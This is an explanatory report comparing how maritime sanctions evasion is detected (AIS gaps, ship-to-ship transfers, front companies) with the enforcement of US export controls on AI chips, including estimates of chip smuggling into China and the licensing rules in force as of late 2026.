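# Lessons from maritime sanctions evasion for enforcing AI chip export controls

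## What is controlled, and how ships and chips are tracked

Maritime sanctions evasion is the movement of goods by sea in breach of sanctions, usually by hiding where a cargo came from, who owns it or where the ship has been. Governments have spent decades trying to stop it, mostly for shipments of oil, coal and arms. Chip export controls are much newer. An export control bars a good from going to certain buyers or countries without a government licence. The United States extended such controls to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which mainly target China.

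Officials enforcing maritime sanctions and chip export controls both look for diversion, the sending of a controlled good to a buyer or country other than the one listed in the paperwork. To find it, they need to know what the good is, who has it and where it is, and most of that information comes from the people they are checking. Shipping has had far longer to develop identity numbers, registers and position signals. The chip trade has few of these, though its goods come from a handful of makers, while oil comes from thousands of wells.

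### Who sanctions which cargo

Much of the modern record of maritime sanctions evasion involves oil from Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and goods moving in and out of North Korea. The legal authority for the sanctions differs from case to case.

The United States leads on sanctions against Iran. Its statutes go back more than a decade and apply to foreigners as well as Americans, so a bank or trader in a third country that helps move Iranian oil risks US sanctions. In *The Maritime Sector*, a survey from the law firm Holland & Knight, Levitt and Liu (2026) trace the 2025 campaign to a presidential memorandum that February, which called for cutting Iran's oil exports to zero.

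Restrictions on Russian oil were looser. From December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union stopped most of their seaborne purchases, but they let their shipping companies and insurers keep serving Russian cargoes bound elsewhere if the buyer paid no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel for crude. The restrictions on Venezuelan oil are mostly American. OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs financial sanctions, sanctioned the state oil company PDVSA in January 2019, and Washington has since loosened and tightened the restrictions several times through licenses for particular companies.

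North Korea is the only one of the four cases in which the sanctions come mainly from the United Nations Security Council, whose resolutions bind every member state. The resolutions impose an arms embargo, ban North Korean coal exports, limit the country's refined petroleum imports to 500,000 barrels a year, and forbid cargo transfers at sea with North Korean ships. The Council has no navy or customs service, so it relies on member states to enforce them.

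The most common tool in most of these programmes is designation, which means putting a named ship, firm or person on a sanctions list. Americans are barred from almost all dealings with a party that OFAC has designated. Levitt and Liu count well over 300 vessels, mostly tankers, that OFAC added in 2025, and more than 1,800 under OFAC sanctions in total, a rise of over 46 percent since 2024. The total includes ships that OFAC never listed by name, because sanctions automatically cover any ship that is at least half owned by designated parties. OFAC has also targeted businesses connected to the ships, including insurers, brokers, technical managers, port operators, company-formation agents and small Chinese refineries. Officials call the tankers the shadow fleet. They are often old, with hidden owners, and they carry sanctioned oil outside the usual insurance and oversight.

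### How authorities identify a ship

A merchant ship has several identifiers, some more lasting than others. The name is the easiest to change, since the owner only has to file a form and repaint it on the ship. The flag is the country where the owner has registered the ship. That country's law governs the ship, and its officials are responsible for the ship's condition, but owners can switch registers, and many registers accept ships from anywhere.

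A ship can change its name, flag or owner, so the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, runs a numbering scheme in which each hull keeps the same number from construction to scrapping. An IMO number has seven digits, and the last is a check on the other six. If the first six are multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn and the results are added up, the sum should end in the seventh digit. For the number 9074729, the sum is 63 + 0 + 35 + 16 + 21 + 4 = 139, which ends in 9. This check catches typing errors but not a crew using another ship's valid number. To detect that, investigators compare the number with the hull's known dimensions and past movements.

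Ownership is harder to trace. The registered owner is often a company with one ship and no other business. A second firm may manage the vessel, a third may hire it for the voyage, and a fourth may own the oil. Insurance gives officials another way to monitor and control ships. Most ports require proof that a tanker is insured against oil spills, and a dozen mutual insurers, the International Group of P&I Clubs, cover roughly 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Because most of those insurers are based in countries that joined the Russian price cap, governments could make cover conditional on compliance with the cap. Such wide coverage also makes a ship with no insurer, or an unknown one, stand out. According to Levitt and Liu, OFAC treats this as a warning sign, along with frequent changes of name and flag.

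### What AIS reports

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio system through which a ship broadcasts its own identity and position. It began as a way to avoid collisions. International rules require an AIS transponder on every cargo ship of 300 gross tonnage or more that makes international voyages. Other ships, shore stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts.

The transponder sends two main kinds of message. The first gives the ship's position, course and speed, using data from its satellite-navigation receiver, and goes out every few seconds under way or every three minutes at anchor. The second goes out every six minutes and gives the ship's IMO number, name, type, destination and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). An installer enters the fixed details when fitting the transponder, and the crew type in the destination and draught.

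All of these fields come from the ship itself. Nobody ashore checks a position before it is broadcast, and the ordinary signal has no cryptographic signature to tie it to one ship. A crew can switch the transponder off or broadcast a false position or identity, which is called spoofing. Captains may lawfully switch it off where the signal would endanger the ship, such as in pirate waters, so a gap in the track is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself. Investigators then turn to evidence the crew does not supply, above all satellite images.

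### Moving cargo from ship to ship

A ship-to-ship transfer moves cargo between two vessels at sea. In an oil transfer, the tankers come alongside each other, and the crews hang fenders between the hulls, connect hoses and pump the oil across. A large cargo takes about a day. Much of this trade is lawful and routine. The biggest tankers sit too deep for many harbours, so they pass part of their load to smaller tankers, and traders split or combine cargoes to suit their customers.

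After a ship-to-ship transfer, the receiving tanker's port records show nothing wrong because it never called at the sanctioned port, and its papers may give the oil a different origin. OFAC's list of warning signs therefore groups such transfers with falsified documents and the blending or relabelling of oil. The transfer does leave traces. The two ships' AIS tracks may run together at walking pace for a day, the receiving tanker may sit several metres deeper than it did the week before without having entered a port, and a satellite may photograph the pair.

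### Which chips need a licence, and for whom

BIS defines a controlled chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, publishes a speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for its H200, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its older H100 has the same TPP but slower memory. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. The strictest category of control starts at a TPP of 4,800 and also covers some smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre.

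A chip's speed determines whether it is controlled. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination country and, separately, on the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company that is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company takes delivery. Without that rule, a Chinese firm could open a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and order from there. The requirement later became linked to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce from that May. When exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too, BIS confirmed that it had not in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing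 Items* (2026), dated 31 May.

Like OFAC's fifty-percent rule for ships, the test depends on who owns the party named on the paperwork, so both are only as reliable as the ownership records.

### From Nvidia to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the H200. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, commonly eight in each, and sell them to cloud companies directly or through distributors and resellers. The cloud company installs the servers in a data centre and may rent out computing time to customers who never see the hardware. A chip can therefore pass through four or five companies on its way to the person using it, and Nvidia may have a contract with only the first.

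Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a US political scandal over alleged chip diversion to China, shows why the length of the chain matters. Chris McGuire reviewed the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

 

According to McGuire, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's customers. One possible source was Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. A supplier needs no licence to sell to Aivres because a sale inside the United States is not an export, even when the buyer has a Chinese parent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told senators that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for whom his customers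 sold to.

Each company in the supply chain keeps serial numbers and sales records, but no public register combines them, and chips don't broadcast their positions as ships do. Officials rely on export filings, sellers' checks of their customers, and end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to confirm that the goods listed in the paperwork are there. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add a technical check on the chips' location.

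### The law in early December 2026

| Chip | Buyer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| H200 class | Company in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets set conditions |
| Blackwell class | Company in China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip | Chinese-headquartered company in a third country | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip | Other company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence |
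| Any controlled chip | US-headquartered company in those five countries | No licence, subject to reporting |
| Any controlled chip | Data centre anywhere that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered firms | Licence, with case-by-case review |

Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses license applications by default. The presumption also covered the H200 until 15 January 2026, when the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second are now eligible for case-by-case review. The H200 is under both limits, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed them, so selling those chips to China is still banned. The ban is agency policy, and BIS could revise it as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act,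 which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months.

The H200 can be exported to China only under strict conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received for domestic use. The Chinese recipient must screen its users, and the license application must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must first go to the United States, where it incurs a 25 percent tariff.

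Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who allege that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping without giving a reason. By then Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considers those chips to have already reached China.

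The newest control is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS released on 16 November and took effect three days later. Its authorship is unusual, as BIS credits the writing to the Treasury (OFAC's parent department) and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

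Exporters now need a licence to ship chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers in these countries with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Chinese parent, by contrast, triggers a licence requirement anywhere abroad.

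The other part concerns renting. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The new rule requires a licence when the supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to firms with Chinese headquarters or parents. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold equals the computing power of about 760 H100s, or roughly 95 eight-chip servers, which is a small installation by the standards of AI training.

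The rule treats linked data centres as one, so operators cannot escape the limit by spreading the work over several sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and calls those claims "contestable".

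### Cutting income and denying a good

Oil sanctions and chip controls have different purposes. Most oil sanctions aim to cut the seller's income. The Russian price cap is the clearest case. Its designers wanted Moscow to earn less from its oil, but they also wanted the oil to keep flowing because they feared a jump in world prices. Suppose a sanctioned country exports a million barrels a day, and evasion costs it $15 a barrel in discounts and $5 in extra freight. It loses $20 million a day even though every barrel reaches a refinery. Even the target of zero oil exports for Iran is meant to cut income, since the oil itself does the United States no harm in a Chinese refinery.

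Arms embargoes and the chip controls are both meant to keep a product from the buyer. BIS justifies the November rule by what Chinese firms could do with the computing power, from weapons development to cyber-espionage. A smuggled chip computes just as fast if the buyer paid twice the list price, so the seller's lost margin or the buyer's extra expense is at best a side benefit. North Korea faces both kinds of sanctions, with the coal ban aimed at its income and the arms embargo and fuel limit at its supplies.

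Denial is still a matter of degree. A single missile can matter, whereas a few dozen chips will not train a leading model, and the 12-million threshold reflects that. The January rule goes further and allows chips through in large numbers, on terms that BIS intends to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. The success of the chip controls therefore depends on how much computing power China obtains, and how soon. Higher prices help only to the extent that they reduce or delay what China obtains, so an enforcer has to start by counting chips.

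## Estimating how much gets through

Smugglers hide their shipments, so every estimate of the total rests on indirect evidence. Analysts of sanctioned oil can follow the AIS tracks of a world fleet of only a few thousand tankers. Chips emit no such signal, so researchers compare trade records or extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. Both methods leave a wide margin of error.

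### Counting tankers that go dark

*Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most ambitious public counts of sanctioned oil. The researchers studied "dark ships", their term for crude oil tankers that switch off their AIS transponders to avoid detection. These overlap with the shadow fleet, though some shadow tankers keep broadcasting. The researchers used more than 330 million AIS records from 2017 to 2023, covering about 2,160 tankers a year. They excluded refined-product tankers because those cargoes vary too much to estimate.

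Nobody has a reliable list of dark ships, so the researchers couldn't train a program on known examples. They instead used clustering, which groups items by similarity without labelled cases.

They first gave each trip a score. A trip scored 1 if it started or ended at a port in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela or Russia after sanctions on that country began. They checked every other trip for two warning signs. The first was a long AIS gap during which the ship could have reached a sanctioned port or met another tanker that was also not transmitting. A gap counted as long if it exceeded 99 percent of that ship's own intervals between signals. The second was odd movement, such as low or uneven speed or a roundabout route. A trip with both signs scored 1, a trip with one scored 0.5, and a trip with neither scored 0.

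Each ship then has five measurements: its average trip score, its age, the size of its operator's fleet, the inspection record of its flag, and the share of trips on which it sat almost still for two weeks. The K-means clustering algorithm treats each ship as a point in five-dimensional space. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each ship to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average position of its ships, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers ran this for each year and labelled the more suspicious group "dark".

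The dark group averaged 555 tankers, about a quarter of the fleet. Membership was fairly stable, with about a fifth of tankers in the group every year they were active and two-thirds never in it.

The researchers estimated how much oil the dark ships carried by adding up the ships' capacity for each trip from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia, assuming full loads. When a trip had a long gap, they assigned it to the sanctioned country whose port the ship had most plausibly visited. The result was 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month, or about 2.2 million barrels a day.

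The team also bought satellite images to check some of its classifications. One image from August 2022 showed a flagged tanker loading at Iran's Kharg Island with its transponder off. These checks start from ships the model has already flagged, so they can't show how many it missed.

The count could be too low or too high. Roughly 700 more crude tankers a year broadcast no AIS signal, so the method can't detect them. Some had been laid up or retired, but others were probably carrying sanctioned oil. The total may also include legal cargo, because a tanker carrying Russian crude lawfully under the price cap still scores 1 for the trip.

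Another weakness of k-means is that it always returns two groups when set to find two, even if the ships don't divide naturally into two. The dark share of the fleet peaked at 29.7 percent in 2017, the year before the United States reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute the later decline mainly to new tankers joining the fleet, slow scrapping of old ones and closer scrutiny. Even so, such a high starting share suggests that the dark group includes some ships that are merely old and belong to small operators.

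The study's most quotable figure, 9.3 million tonnes, needs care because the shares given for it conflict. The abstract describes it as nearly half of global seaborne crude exports, while the introduction puts it at 7 percent of all crude exports. These can't both be right, because ships carry more than three-quarters of the oil trade. If 9.3 million tonnes is 7 percent, the world exports about 133 million tonnes a month, and at least 100 million should go by sea. If it is half of seaborne exports, only about 19 million tonnes a month go by sea.

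The "half" is a share of the exports that Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, lists as seaborne, and that list evidently omits most of the trade. If the total is instead taken as 100 million tonnes, dark tankers carried about 9 percent of seaborne crude. The 15 percent that the abstract says went to China is a share of the dark-shipped oil, not of world exports.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

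A lawful export should appear in the customs records of both the exporting and the importing country. Mirror statistics compare the two records. A large gap means that the countries recorded the goods differently or that one didn't record them at all, but finding out why takes other evidence.

Chinese imports of "Malaysian" crude are the best-known case. Chinese customs recorded about 1.4 million barrels a day from Malaysia in 2024, while Malaysia's own fields produced only about half a million. Comparing imports with production instead of exports is a stricter test, because a country can't keep selling more of its own crude than it pumps. At least 900,000 barrels a day, or about 45 million tonnes over the year, must have come from somewhere else. The real excess was larger, because Malaysia also refines its own crude and sells some to other customers.

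Analysts attribute most of the excess to Iranian crude that was moved between ships off the Malaysian coast. Chinese customs data for the same period show almost no oil from Iran, which is consistent with this explanation. Some of the excess may have passed through Malaysian terminals that lawfully store foreign oil, but customs entries are supposed to name the country that produced the oil, so a Saudi cargo stored in Malaysia should still appear as Saudi.

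The Malaysian figures also suggest that the tanker study understates China's role. The study traced 117 million tonnes to China over seven years, but it counted only direct shipments from sanctioned countries. The Malaysian excess in 2024 alone equals nearly two-fifths of that amount.

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and models, found a similar mismatch in server trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

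False paperwork would produce this pattern. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers, bound for another Asian country, that a shipper had allegedly declared as electric components. If they had left, Malaysia's figures for server exports would not have included them. A Chinese importer has less reason to misdeclare the goods, because selling these chips is legal inside China. The same shipment could therefore be recorded as components when it leaves Malaysia and as servers when it arrives in China.

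There are innocent explanations too:

- Malaysia may record a server sent through Hong Kong or Singapore as an export to that place, while China records it as coming from Malaysia.
- The two customs services may classify the same machine differently, for example as a server and as computer parts.
- Goods that only pass through Malaysia may never enter its export figures, even if the Chinese importer names Malaysia as the source.
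- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Freight and timing can explain only a small part of a sixfold difference over two years, though routing and classification could explain much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, a study of discrepancies in China's trade figures, leaves Hong Kong out of its main comparison because re-exports there make mirror statistics unreliable. It also shows how common gaps are. For nine other trading partners, including Malaysia, the combined discrepancy in China's exports was about $74 billion in 2018 and $10 billion in 2024.

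Some gaps come from deception unrelated to export controls. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog attributes part of the large gap between US and Chinese trade figures to American under-reporting of imports, which have faced steep tariffs since 2018. International customs codes also don't separate servers with controlled AI chips from ordinary ones, so even if the $3.2 billion leak is real, it may include unrestricted goods.

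Shipments into Malaysia are inconclusive evidence of diversion to China. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, but it may also have been a transit point for China. The March 2025 shipments alone were worth more than half the two-year server gap, so a leak the size of that gap could easily go unnoticed in a genuine construction boom.

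### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates how much computing power was smuggled into China by all routes. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A B200 counts as about 2.5, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, as about 0.15.

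The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for some work. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the H20 runs trained models better than the H100, despite its low score in this unit.

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then reach a customer in China. Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points. Because the same chips pass through both points, it treated the results as two estimates of one quantity and didn't add them together.

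The estimate for diversion out of the supply chain adds up allegations from indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of it. In the first, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second, Megaspeed, accounts for another 111,000. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026) counted only the chips named in six months of government records, and it also describes its total as almost certainly too low.

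Epoch AI lowered its total because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the total up to account for undiscovered smuggling. A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that last step.

If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's and all of those in the other cases, that makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median assumption is that reporting of this kind is 80 percent accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect four-fifths, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone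 can produce nearly all of that spread.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 percent after looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it estimates are detected 25 and 33 percent of the time. It reasons that chip smuggling resembles financial fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That reasoning fits a company with invoices and customs entries better than a trader who sells a few dozen chips and disappears.

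The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

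For 2025 it widened the range of sellers, and it allowed for bigger dealers between April and July, when Washington had banned the H20 and *The Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports without a broker. The resulting median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Both sets of results have a long upper tail, and averaging them raised the median to 660,000 and narrowed the range. The narrowing is only justified if the errors in the two estimates are independent. But several reported cases appear in both, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that *The Financial Times* found on sale came from the alleged Supermicro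 scheme. The published range is therefore probably too narrow.

The $3.2 billion Malaysian server gap can serve as a rough check on the median estimate. The cases in Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent before the smugglers' markup. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the median. That share is believable for one country on the route, though it doesn't rule out the innocent explanations for the gap.

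### Why an earlier estimate was lower

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model covered two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, cloud companies acting as fronts buy in bulk and send on part of what they receive.

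Epoch AI's headline estimate is almost five times the CNAS figure, mostly because it covers 2025 as well as 2024 and measures computing power instead of counting chips. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate is 169,000 chips, compared with 136,000 in its rerun of the CNAS model.

The remaining difference comes from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI assumed that 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 percent, with more of the older and slower A100. Measured in H100-equivalents, the gap for 2024 widens to 159,000 for Epoch AI against 103,000 for CNAS. Blackwell chips arrived in volume in 2025, and Epoch AI's median for that year is 480,000 H100-equivalents.

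The two estimates are close for 2024, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS work. ChinaTalk, which puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, also started from the CNAS figure. Its median estimate for 2025 alone rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, when a single indictment made the Supermicro allegations public. Another indictment could change the estimate by a similar amount.

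### Whether the controls are failing

Nvidia used to say there was "no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Few people outside the company would defend that claim now, and the disagreement is over whether enough chips are diverted to defeat the controls.

Those who think smuggling undermines the controls can point to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's computing power. Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful imports and domestic production. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents makes the smuggled share 35 percent, with a range of 19 to 57 percent. CNAS had already concluded in 2025 that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls.

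*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that much power would run about a million of them. This is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

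Researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Those traces can show which chips a developer used, but not whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in another country.

This reading holds only if the chips are also useful to the developers that matter. A thousand small buyers with a few servers each can't train a leading model together. ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips work well in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them, but says other engineers may be able to. Some orders are large enough to make maintaining the chips worthwhile. CNAS cites a single customer's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

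The argument that the controls still constrain China starts with its share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere, as one would expect if the controls were keeping out the fastest chips.

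Epoch AI bases these shares on customs records, which could miss chips that travelled under false descriptions. But its median estimate for smuggled chips was only about 3 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025. Even if the records missed all of those chips, China's share would rise to about 13 percent, or about 17 percent at the top of the range. China also can't easily make up the difference itself, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

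Prices also offer some evidence that supply is limited. Smuggled chips often sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if chips were plentiful. Rental prices suggested otherwise, at least in 2024, when *The Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

This second reading depends on what China would have bought without the controls. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 have about as much computing power as the chips smuggled over two years, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If Chinese companies wanted that many once the rules allowed it, the controls had probably been preventing a lot of purchases.

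It also depends on rented chips not filling the gap. ChinaTalk's count, which covers the period to the end of 2025, includes them:

| Source of China's computing power | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
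| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese companies got more than twice as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, and most of the renting was legal at the time. Delays over long distances seem unlikely to rule out large training runs on rented chips, because the chips in a run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. ChinaTalk argues that the delays do make rented chips unsuitable, but Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese company that had already trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, carrying its data there on hard drives. November's rule on remote access could therefore affect China's total computing power more than a successful campaign against smuggling would.

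On balance, the evidence suggests that the controls still limit China's supply of AI chips, though many get through. Smuggling has added substantially to Chinese developers' small supply of computing power, but China's total remains far below America's. Smuggling has also grown about as fast as world AI computing capacity, which has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's median estimates for smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the chips already in China would make up only about 1 percent of world capacity a year later.

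## Finding the real buyer behind a front company

Megaspeed accounts for about two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Because one buyer can account for so much, enforcers need to know who controls it. The buyer named on an order may be a front company, a firm that buys or owns something on behalf of a hidden party. Smugglers of sanctioned oil have used front companies for decades, and investigators have exposed many of these companies with ordinary company records.

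### Nominees and single-ship companies

Shipowners have an ordinary reason to put each ship in its own company. If the ship spills oil, the people harmed can claim against that company but usually not against the rest of the fleet. This also limits the damage from sanctions. When OFAC designates the company that owns one ship, the sister ships belong to other companies on paper, so investigators must show who is behind those companies before the sanctions extend to them.

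Nominees make the real buyer harder to find because they hold shares or a directorship in their own names while someone else gives the instructions. An article from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, describes a network that used nominees and ran through Azerbaijan. Its organisers installed a few people, mostly Moldovan passport holders and some of them relatives, as owners of a series of ship management companies. The network included about 35 ageing tankers and a separate shipping business that dealt openly with less strict markets.

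Many of the firms were registered at the same few apartments and commercial units in one city. Companies are cheap to create, but trusted nominees and usable addresses are harder to find, so organisers reuse them. An investigator who sorts a register by address or director can therefore link dozens of apparently unrelated firms.

*Beneath the Harbor*, by the sanctions lawyer Samuel Bickett (2024), describes similar overlaps in Hong Kong. Two companies that tried to arrange large oil deals with the Iranian firm Sahara Thunder had the same two shareholders, the same director and the same secretary. Another Hong Kong company, Piraclinos, presented itself as a seller of fertiliser and charcoal, but customs data showed that it had shipped millions of dollars' worth of integrated circuits to a sanctioned Russian company. Its listed owners and directors kept changing.

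Matching names and addresses shows that companies are linked, but it may not reveal who controls them. It is also slow. Bickett notes that American officials take months or years to investigate and sanction a company, while a new one in Hong Kong takes days to set up. By 2024 the United States had imposed ten rounds of sanctions on a single Iranian oil network, Triliance, that targeted 31 Hong Kong companies.

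### New names and false flags

An owner can also change the ship's identity. The sanctioned tanker Bella 1 became the Marinera while American forces were pursuing it in the winter of 2025–26. The ship took a Russian flag, and someone painted the new name on the hull by hand, according to UK Finance. The American forces already knew which ship they were following and seized it in January 2026.

Other ships fly the flag of a country that never registered them. Sometimes the crew makes the claim without any papers, and sometimes the owner has bought certificates from a fraudulent registry, a private business that poses as a country's official ship register. The tanker Skipper was flying Guyana's flag when US forces seized it off Venezuela in December 2025, but Guyana's maritime authority said the ship was not on its register.

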